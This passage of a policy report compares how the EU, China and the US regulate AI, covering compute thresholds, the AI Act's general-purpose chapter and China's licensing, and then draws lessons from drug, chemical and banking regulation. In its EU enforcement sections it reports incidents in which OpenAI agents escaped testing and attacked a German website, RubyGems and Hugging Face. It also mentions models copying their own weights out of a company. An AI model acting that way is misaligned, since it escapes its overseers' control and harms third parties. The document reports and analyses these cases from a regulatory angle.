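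A body's purpose affects which dangers it notices and how well it understands them. Stix describes coordinators, which bring together other people's efforts; analysers, which gather and interpret information; developers, which write policy proposals; and investigators, which check whether companies and governments obey the rules. An investigator founded to check hiring tools would learn a great deal about employers but have no reason to examine a model's skill at hacking. An analyser with a broad remit would be more likely to notice a new danger but might not understand it well. Stix expects a body with a single topic to become expert in it quickly, and one with many topics to depend on outside specialists.

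Stix also gives an example of how hard it can be to add a purpose to an institution later. Several governments appointed commissioners to speak for future generations in ordinary policymaking, but the role was hard to add to structures designed without it, and most of the attempts failed after a short time. A government that made its employment regulator responsible for catastrophic risk might have similar trouble. Stix thinks founding a new institution can be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one. Britain founded a new one in 2023 when it set up the taskforce that became AISI.

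### The history of a number

Model-based rules can also outlast the reasons for them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might begin by looking for models trained with more computing than any before, and gave 10^26 operations in a footnote as a figure that would qualify. They warned that their definition wasn't precise enough for regulation. Later that year, President Biden used the same figure in an executive order. The figure then appeared in SB 1047 and SB 53, the second of which became law eight months after President Trump rescinded the order.

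While companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, governments could use the threshold to tell which companies to watch and what to prepare for, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. But Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

One reason is that newer models work through a problem before they answer and do better with more computing time at that stage, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens or hundreds of small models can work together as one system. Each model might fall below the threshold even if the whole system was more dangerous than a single large model above it.

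Training is also becoming harder to measure. Suppose a developer uses 0.6 × 10^26 operations for pretraining, 0.3 × 10^26 for later training that rewards good answers, and 0.2 × 10^26 to have another model write practice material. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts, 0.9 × 10^26 without the practice material, and 0.6 × 10^26 for pretraining alone. Only the first total would bring the model under SB 53. The California law counts both pretraining and later training, but other choices about what to count remain. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game the rules if regulators let them leave out repeated work and discarded versions. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder question of whether a small model should count as covered if a larger, covered model designed its architecture.

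Legislators could drop the proxy threshold and apply the law to any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then avoid the law by never testing for the ability. Updating the threshold regularly would help with some of these problems, but someone needs the authority to do it. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definition, but the legislature has to enact them.

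### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research. New kinds of model appear every few months, but the list of companies that can spend $1 billion a year on this research changes less often, and legislators can follow it without technical training. The proposal's sample trigger also counts money that a company plans to spend in the current year, so it could cover a new entrant before that company finishes its first large model.

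This answers the misfit argument well, because the law would apply before there was a product to classify. It could also deal with dangers that come from combining models. For example, a company might have one model that is very good at acting on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that does know about them. A regulator who looked at either alone could miss the risk of using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models, which would avoid arguments about what counts as a "new" model.

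A company might try to avoid company-based rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. But if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they think company-based rules would still be necessary but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for what else would be needed. If open models are only months behind the frontier, this is already a serious gap.

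The choice of measure can also leave gaps. SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research but sold nothing. The sample trigger would cover that laboratory, but research is getting cheaper in some respects, so a fixed dollar threshold could become as outdated as a fixed computing threshold.

Even if a law covers the right companies, it must also settle what they have to do. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) criticizes American law for not requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a stronger arrangement, in which every frontier developer would have to follow an industry body's legally binding rules. A government agency would supervise the body, and developers could appeal to the agency and then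 to a federal court. Such a body could update its rules faster than a legislature could. But it could also become the strongest interest group of all, because the companies it regulates would have a large say in writing its rules.

### How to recognise lock-in

The wording of a new law doesn't settle whether it will lock in. Its later history can, if one knows what to look for:

| Evidence | Adaptation | Lock-in |
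|---|---|---|
| Scope | Legislators extend the law to models or developers outside the listed uses | Amendments only add more uses to the list |
| Time | New duties take effect at least as soon as in places without an earlier law | They take effect noticeably later |
| Old categories | Officials apply existing powers and definitions to the new duties | Legislators or courts reject a duty because it doesn't match a listed use |

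The comparison with other places is essential because frontier laws can be slow or weak for reasons unrelated to earlier rules. SB 53 lost its wider reporting trigger in political bargaining, but someone who read only the final text might have blamed habits inherited from product safety. Drafts, committee reports and lobbyists' letters are therefore better evidence than the statute. Lock-in would be particularly clear if a developer avoided new duties by declaring that its model was not intended for any of the listed uses.

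Separate acts are harder to classify. Illinois, for example, passed a frontier law in addition to its older law on video interviews. This was neither adaptation nor lock-in, because legislators didn't extend the old law and there is no sign that it delayed the new one.

The relevant delay begins when evidence of the danger becomes public, which may be well before anyone introduces a bill.

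## Did use-based rules in Europe and China expand to general-purpose models?

The European Union offers the best test so far of the lock-in objection. Its AI Act began as a law about listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared. They had to decide whether the same framework could cover a model with no particular use. China instead wrote a separate rule for each kind of AI service, and it had binding rules for chatbots two years before Europe did.

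### A law built on intended purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The duties attached to a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and left most AI alone. "High-risk" systems fell between these two groups. They included safety components of products such as medical devices, and software for listed purposes in eight areas, among them employment, education and policing. The Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, still gives CV-sorting software as an example. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document how it worked and put it through a conformity assessment.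 The provider could then add the CE mark, which is also used on toys and lifts.

This is ordinary European product-safety law. *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that such law suits single-purpose products better than general-purpose models.

Suppose that in 2021 one company sold a program for ranking job applicants and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. The ranking program's provider would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements because the program's purpose was on the list of high-risk uses, while OpenAI would have had to meet none of them because GPT-3 had no intended purpose. If a bank built its own ranking program on GPT-3, the bank would have become the provider and had to document a model that only OpenAI understood.

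General-purpose models already existed when the AI Act was proposed. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. They trace the proposal's gap in covering such models to a Commission white paper of February 2020, which had already defined high risk by sector and intended use, and they call this path dependence.

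The white paper drew on earlier debates about statistical tools. American courts used one of these, COMPAS, to predict reoffending, and it consisted mainly of a regression on a handful of variables. Another was Cambridge Analytica's matrix of correlations between Facebook likes and personality traits. Neither tool's maker called it AI, but journalists and policymakers did. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy. By 2021 it defined AI as software that produces outputs for objectives set by humans. The new definition left out autonomy, which became important again a few years later because of AI agents.

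The timing fits Boine and Rolnick's explanation, though the Commission may also have preferred a framework that its officials already knew how to run.

### Stretching the list, then giving up on it

The first attempt to deal with general-purpose AI would have written the existing gap into law. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, proposed a clause stating that merely offering a general-purpose system would bring no duties. France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022. On 6 December 2022 the governments agreed on a text that extended the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, and left the details to a later Commission act.

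That text let a provider escape the duties by stating in its instructions that it excluded all high-risk uses, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The approach is a clear sign of lock-in, because the governments had recognised that these models fell outside the list of high-risk uses but found no way to regulate them except through that list. A model's ability to attack a power company's network would have created no duty, because the entry on critical infrastructure concerned AI that helps to run a network safely.

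Companies wanted even this removed. In autumn 2022 a coalition led by BSA, a software trade group, wrote that including general-purpose AI would depart from the act's risk-based approach. In a paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine later published, OpenAI similarly argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The argument has some merit, since a hairdresser's booking assistant and a hiring tool pose very different risks even if the same model runs both. But the episode also shows how early a framework can gain defenders. Before any company had spent anything on compliance, the industry was already using the proposal's own logic to argue against extending it.

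ChatGPT came out six days before the governments agreed on their text. Boine and Rolnick write that its release made policymakers realise how significant the gap was. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" that would apply regardless of how the models were used.

The last serious resistance came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on models. They argued that the risk lies in the application, not the technology, and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany also had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It is hard to say how much of the opposition came from attachment to the use-based framework and how much from industrial policy, because the framework gave the governments a respectable argument for what they already wanted.

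Negotiators settled the matter that December by removing the escape clause and writing a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It placed light duties on every developer of such a model and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models.

### What the separate chapter requires

European Commission guidance from 2025 treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements.

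The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from abilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Bruegel put GPT-4 at about twice this threshold and Meta's Llama 2 far below it. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but the European threshold is easier to correct than California's. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the Parliament or the governments object.

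A developer in this tier must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The legislators took the definition of a serious incident from the rules for high-risk systems. It covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Like the definition in California's SB 53, it is mostly limited to harm that has already occurred.

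The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts led the drafting, with Yoshua Bengio among the working-group chairs, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Its safety chapter, for the systemic-risk tier, names four dangers that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
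- loss of control;
- cyberattack;
- harmful manipulation.

A developer that signs the code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model, and must normally let outsiders evaluate it. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The code's examples of such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. This wording fits an escaped agent that breaks into another firm far better than SB 53's does.

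The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law.

The finished chapter has three kinds of ancestor:

| Part of the rules for models | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Duties that depend on placing a model on the market; technical documentation; incident reports; withdrawal and recall | Product safety |
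| The term "systemic risk"; information requests; binding commitments; fines as a share of turnover; enforcement by the Commission | Competition law and the rules for large online platforms |
| The compute presumption; adversarial testing; protection of weights; assessment of loss of control | The debate on frontier AI |

The EU did not extend the conformity assessment to general-purpose models. A developer can release a frontier model in Europe without a CE mark or anyone's approval, although the code calls for a report before release.

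### A square peg in a round hole

Boine and Rolnick compare adding such provisions late in the process to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the act, similarly says its mix of product-safety and fundamental-rights criteria is not adapted to AI models, according to Bruegel.

The objection is partly that the act is inconsistent. The systemic-risk tier classifies risk by model, while the rest of the act classifies it by use, so that the same software can be high-risk in a bank and unregulated in a video game. The tier makes no sense if risk depends on use, but if some models are dangerous whatever people do with them, the rest of the act is based on a wrong premise.

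But a law can rest on more than one theory of risk. Road-safety law regulates both how manufacturers build cars and how people drive them. The inconsistency matters only if a risk falls under neither part of the law, and Bruegel identifies a possible example. A model that works with plug-ins and other companies' software can create risks that nobody would find by examining the model alone. If an agent built from several models damages a company's network, each developer might have met its own duties.

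The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, partly keeps and partly abandons the use-based approach. It narrows the definition of a safety component by specifying that a "safety function" must be an intended purpose "as determined by the provider". This change follows the 2021 approach of regulating AI by its intended use and, if anything, applies it more strictly.

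The same law bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A test based only on intended purpose would have been useless here, because few companies advertise an image generator for this. The ban therefore also covers a system that produces such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if its provider has no adequate safeguards. The law's preamble lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and says providers should take account of users who try to get round them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

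This is a more promising carry-over than anything in the hiring rules. A present harm led legislators to write a duty for general-purpose systems based on what users can get a model to do. A developer that learns to prevent foreseeable misuse of an image generator will use some of the same methods to stop a language model from explaining how to make a weapon. But the ban can't have led to the frontier chapter, which came first.

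### Model rules before hiring rules

The order in which Europe's rules have taken effect is the fact hardest to reconcile with the stepping-stone claim. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have not begun. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

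The legislators' stated reason was lack of preparation. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise the rules. Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named a point of contact to the Commission.

No European official has yet enforced the high-risk rules against a hiring tool, so there is no enforcement experience that could have carried over to frontier models. But the earlier work did provide a bill that was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators could add a chapter on general-purpose models to a text that already had definitions, a legal basis and three institutions working on it. A fresh proposal in 2023 would have had to begin with the Commission's drafting, which took about a year after the white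 paper, though it would be hard to show that the whole process would have taken longer.

The Omnibus is also the best example so far of amending a law more quickly than writing a new one, an advantage that Tokson and colleagues expect. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it took effect the following July, whereas the original act took more than three years to pass. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. However, an amendment that put new duties on frontier developers might take longer, because this one mostly gave companies more time and everyone involved faced a deadline in August.

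### What the Commission can do, and has done

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the highest fine in Illinois's frontier AI law is $3 million.

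On paper, the European Commission has extensive access to general-purpose models. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code, and the computers that run it. They can have the same access as the developer's own employees, and can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This resembles the access in level 3 of the audit scheme by Brundage and colleagues. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with the developer in at least the previous twelve months. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

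The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the systemic-risk tier, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mostly ones that had not already been talking to the office informally. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

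On 7 September the European Commission said that it was investigating how thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, and that it had received an incident report from the company (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and a Commission spokesman said the same day that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

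The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Its article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A company could therefore report one runaway swarm of agents and not another. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through Parliament, complained in the summer that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

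In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's commissioner responsible for technology, announced requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received such requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission has not announced a fine or restricted a model.

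The FTC was asking the same two companies similar questions that month. Europe's advantage is that the Commission can then send in testers and order changes without going to court first, although developers can appeal. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that some members of the European Parliament still consider the rules inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Office's director responded by listing these powers, but conceded that the act does not cover military uses.

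### Does the act cover a model before its release?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the act covers models that escape from a test, a question that may decide the investigation. Lawyers told reporters that it does not. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service.

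The exception for testing in real-world conditions might not apply to an agent inside Hugging Face's servers, even though the agent has reached the real world. The act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The drafters chose that phrase in 2021 with hiring tools and medical devices in mind, but it could help a frontier developer in 2026.

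The Commission has some good replies. The exemption stops applying once a developer releases a model, even if the model later causes trouble in an internal test. The developer also has to assess systemic risks, and the Commission's 2025 guidance treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside the act. The worst outcome would be a reporting duty that covered an older, released model but not a stronger one the company was still testing.

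If the lawyers are right, this is the best evidence of lock-in in Europe, though the exemption was only partly inherited. Governments and Parliament added it to the 2021 proposal during negotiations, to protect research. But it rests on an assumption they took from product safety, that a product can hurt people only after somebody sells it or puts it to use. The code of practice partly corrects this by asking developers to assess risks during training, but a developer that hasn't signed the code could rely on the wording of the act.

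### China's three rules

China's first use-based rule covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed or an online shop. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies brought it into force in March 2022. Officials worried most about who controlled the news, but the rule also protected delivery drivers from overly demanding schedules and let users turn off personalised recommendations.

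The second rule, on "deep synthesis", covered software that generates or alters images, voices and text, and required labels on realistic fakes. The agencies issued it five days before ChatGPT came out, and it took effect in January 2023. Although it already applied to text generators, the CAC decided that chatbots needed a rule of their own. It published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures on generative AI took effect that August.

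The first of the three rules created the algorithm registry, and the other two also use it. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file a description of its algorithm, the data behind it and an assessment of its own security. The public can see a short summary. The first published list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

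Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that each narrow rule gave regulators tools and bureaucratic know-how for the next. He compared the algorithm registry to scaffolding. Regulators did not have to foresee general-purpose models, because they could build on the earlier rules when they needed a new one.

If officials were learning from each rule, the next might have taken them less time. The recommendation rule took six months from first public draft to taking effect, the deep-synthesis rule more than eleven, and the generative AI measures four. That the last was the fastest is consistent with Sheehan's argument, but ChatGPT had also made it by far the most urgent, and the second rule took longer than the first.

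The reuse of China's algorithm registry is easier to establish. But officials learn little about a chatbot from a form about one algorithm with one function, so the Cyberspace Administration of China added a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI. The company submits test questions and results, and officials test the model themselves before the public can use it. This is in effect a licence, although the measures don't call it one. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had passed.

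Bruegel, citing the legal scholar Angela Zhang, describes Chinese AI regulation as light-touch and friendly to business. That description fits part of the system. Between April and July 2023, regulators softened a demand that a model's output be true and accurate, and exempted research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer therefore faces very little regulation until it wants to offer a service to the public, when it must pass a strict licensing check.

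### Has China's system reached catastrophic risk?

The tests a Chinese chatbot must pass are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

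A pass mark of 95% is sensible for keeping most forbidden opinions off a public website, but it would be a poor defence against someone who needed a dangerous answer only once. If one in 20 dangerous questions got through, 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one answer.

Chinese officials know about the larger dangers. A 2023 draft of the standard told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it included no tests for these. The same technical committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, adding more on loss of control and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is voluntary, as are the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made in December 2024.

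China's binding rules have stayed closer to their use-based origins. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, a requirement that extends the deep-synthesis rule. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for companion chatbots to address emotional dependence. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI risk only in general terms, and the government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative plan. As of early 2026, China had no binding equivalent of Europe's systemic-risk tier.

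The system could still be useful against catastrophe. The CAC has the power to stop a company, which is the one of the four conditions for carry-over that most American laws fail. If the government decided to test models for skill in cyberattacks, it could add the test to a procedure that every public chatbot already goes through. It would need people who could design the test, and it would still miss models that a company used only internally, as Europe's act may. As Sheehan described, capacity did pass from one rule to the next, but it was largely a capacity to control content.

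### Europe and China compared

Measured from the release of ChatGPT, China was much faster:

| Step | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force before ChatGPT | None | Recommendation algorithms |
| First binding duties for general-purpose AI | August 2025 (32 months after) | August 2023 (8 months after) |
| Regulator able to enforce them | August 2026 (44 months after) | August 2023 (8 months after) |
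| Binding duties on catastrophic risk | August 2025 | None by early 2026 |

Earlier rules explain only part of the difference, because the Chinese measures came from government agencies, which didn't have to persuade a parliament or 27 national governments. California, which had no comprehensive AI law to build on, is a fairer comparison for Europe. Its SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release, five months after the duties in Europe's act but seven months before anyone could enforce those duties. It is therefore unclear whether the use-based framework sped Europe up or slowed it down.

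China reused a procedure already in use and the officials who ran it, so their priorities carried over. Europe reused legal forms, most of which had never been applied to AI, which left it freer to address new risks. It could include loss of control in a code of practice because it had no inspectorate that had spent five years checking hiring tools and expected to continue.

Europe and China both had to bring in knowledge of catastrophic risk from elsewhere. In Europe, much of it came from researchers who had long argued for frontier regulation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the 60 experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel's chair, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near- and long-term concerns, and its members include Anderljung, Bengio and Brundage. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models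 escaping control and on AI that improves itself. Another member, Charlotte Stix, is a partial exception to this reliance on outside knowledge, because she once coordinated the expert group whose ethics guidelines preceded the 2020 white paper.

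## What happened in drugs, chemicals, banking and oil refining?

Europe's rules for general-purpose models are too new to show whether a regulatory framework adapts or becomes rigid, but governments have regulated medicines, chemicals, banks and oil refineries for decades. In all four industries, they had rules and officials for everyday harms before they had to deal with something worse.

### Drugs: the wrong word on the label

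The American Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly targeted impure products and false labels, so a company could legally sell a dangerous medicine as long as the label was accurate. The act also created a corps of federal inspectors, which the government's chief chemist had not wanted. The inspectors collected samples and became very good at spotting violations, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. Their agency later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

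In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and no law required it to do so (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). It then shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country.

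When doctors reported deaths, the FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. At one business, they had to check 20,000 sales slips. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, but the inspector asked around town, traced the sister of a mill worker who had died, and found the bottle on the man's grave. The searchers recovered more than 234 gallons. The other six gallons killed 107 people by Junod's count, and at that rate the whole batch would have killed over 4,000.

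The FDA's inspectors could apply the skills they had learned on adulterated food to a mass poisoning, but they had the legal power to act only by luck. Massengill called its drug an "elixir", which should contain alcohol. The drug contained none, so the FDA could seize it for having a false label. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. The FTC depends on a similar coincidence when it uses its power over deception against AI developers.

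The FDA had wanted a better law since early 1933, when its chief, Walter Campbell, got permission to draft one. His staff exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, a display that a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". Women's groups also campaigned for a new law. The bill stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

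Many scholars say new regulation comes about when a dramatic event rouses the public and elected officials respond. Carpenter and Sin (2007) call this the "tragedy narrative" in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. But not every tragedy has that effect. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years, and those injuries had not led Congress to act. Harm that built up slowly was apparently not enough, even with an active agency and a bill ready to pass.

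Junod says that drafters also quickly added new drug safety requirements to the bill after the poisoning deaths. So most of the text, the staff and the organised supporters came from the agency, but the disaster led to the votes and probably the most important clause.

Under that clause, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency didn't object. The law, passed after an earlier disaster, largely prevented another in the United States by keeping thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, off the market. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the American applicant for more evidence, until doctors abroad linked the drug to thousands of severe birth defects.

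Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill about overpriced and ineffective drugs, and the scandal gave part of it the votes it had lacked. The new standard also covered drugs introduced since 1938, and the FDA eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

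Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, takes a less flattering view, emphasising how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. This is compatible with the stepping-stone claim, which also implies that an existing agency will make use of a crisis. Whether the result is good depends on what the agency does with its new power.

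### Chemicals: forty years with the first draft

Congress was much more lenient with chemicals already on sale. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but some 62,000 existing ones could stay on the market untested. To order tests, the EPA first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. It also had to find that existing data were insufficient. Without test results, the agency often couldn't make the findings it needed to order tests.

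By 2009 the EPA had required tests of about 200 chemicals and restricted five existing ones, according to *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson's 2009 testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes the first national inventory of chemicals in commerce, which officials had to build from nothing under the act. The inventory was useful, but listing a chemical did not establish whether it caused cancer.

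The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because its dangers were well known. After ten years of work, the agency banned most uses in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, wrote that the agency had to show that milder measures, such as warning labels or stricter workplace rules, would not be enough. The EPA had compared a total ban only with taking no further action. The court also objected that the agency had counted lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos often takes decades to kill, and then cited the uncounted lives to justify very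 high costs. On the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

For the next 25 years the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the act. Officials and environmental groups concluded that a law that couldn't stop asbestos couldn't stop anything. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, disputes this. She found from the agency's internal records that the White House budget office had caused most of the delay after lobbying by the asbestos industry. She also found that the EPA had ignored risks to the general public and refused to put a monetary value on the lives saved. Had it used the standard methods of the time, she argues, the benefits would have exceeded the costs. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, had defended the ruling as a check on inefficient regulation.

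If Rothschild is right, the statute was only part of the obstacle, and much of the rest was the officials' belief that the statute was useless. An amendment may not fix this kind of path dependence, because legislators may amend the wrong thing.

Reform came in 2016 without a disaster to prompt it. By the early 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and manufacturers that couldn't easily make different versions of a product for different states wanted a single federal rule. Democrats won a requirement that the EPA ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. In return, they accepted that some federal decisions would override state laws. State AI laws could lead to a similar bargain. The 2016 bargain reduced the states' power before the EPA was ready to use its own. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the agency met only one of its later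 deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals it reviewed.

In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial form of asbestos. In November 2026 the court that had rejected the first ban dismissed every challenge to the second, making it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The judges did not decide whether the ban was sound, because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them (opinion by Judge Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*).

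Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the EPA had failed to support the rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than ordinary administrative law requires. The EPA had also lost under this test in 1991, and the 2016 reform kept it.

Europe fixed a similar problem faster. It had exempted about 100,000 existing chemicals from its rules in 1981, but since 2007 it has required companies to provide safety data on both old and new chemicals. An exemption for existing AI models would matter less in one way, because developers replace their models within months. But it could permanently exempt any model whose weights people had already downloaded.

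### Banking: safe banks in an unsafe system

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. In 2000 Andrew Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. He warned in a speech that year that checking each bank was different from checking whether the financial system could survive, because a decision that is prudent for one bank can be ruinous if every bank makes it.

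Suppose a bank owns mortgage securities worth 100 and owes 92. The difference, 8, is its capital, which absorbs losses. A rule requires capital of at least 8% of assets. If the securities lose 2% of their value, the bank has to sell some of them and repay debt to get back to 8%:

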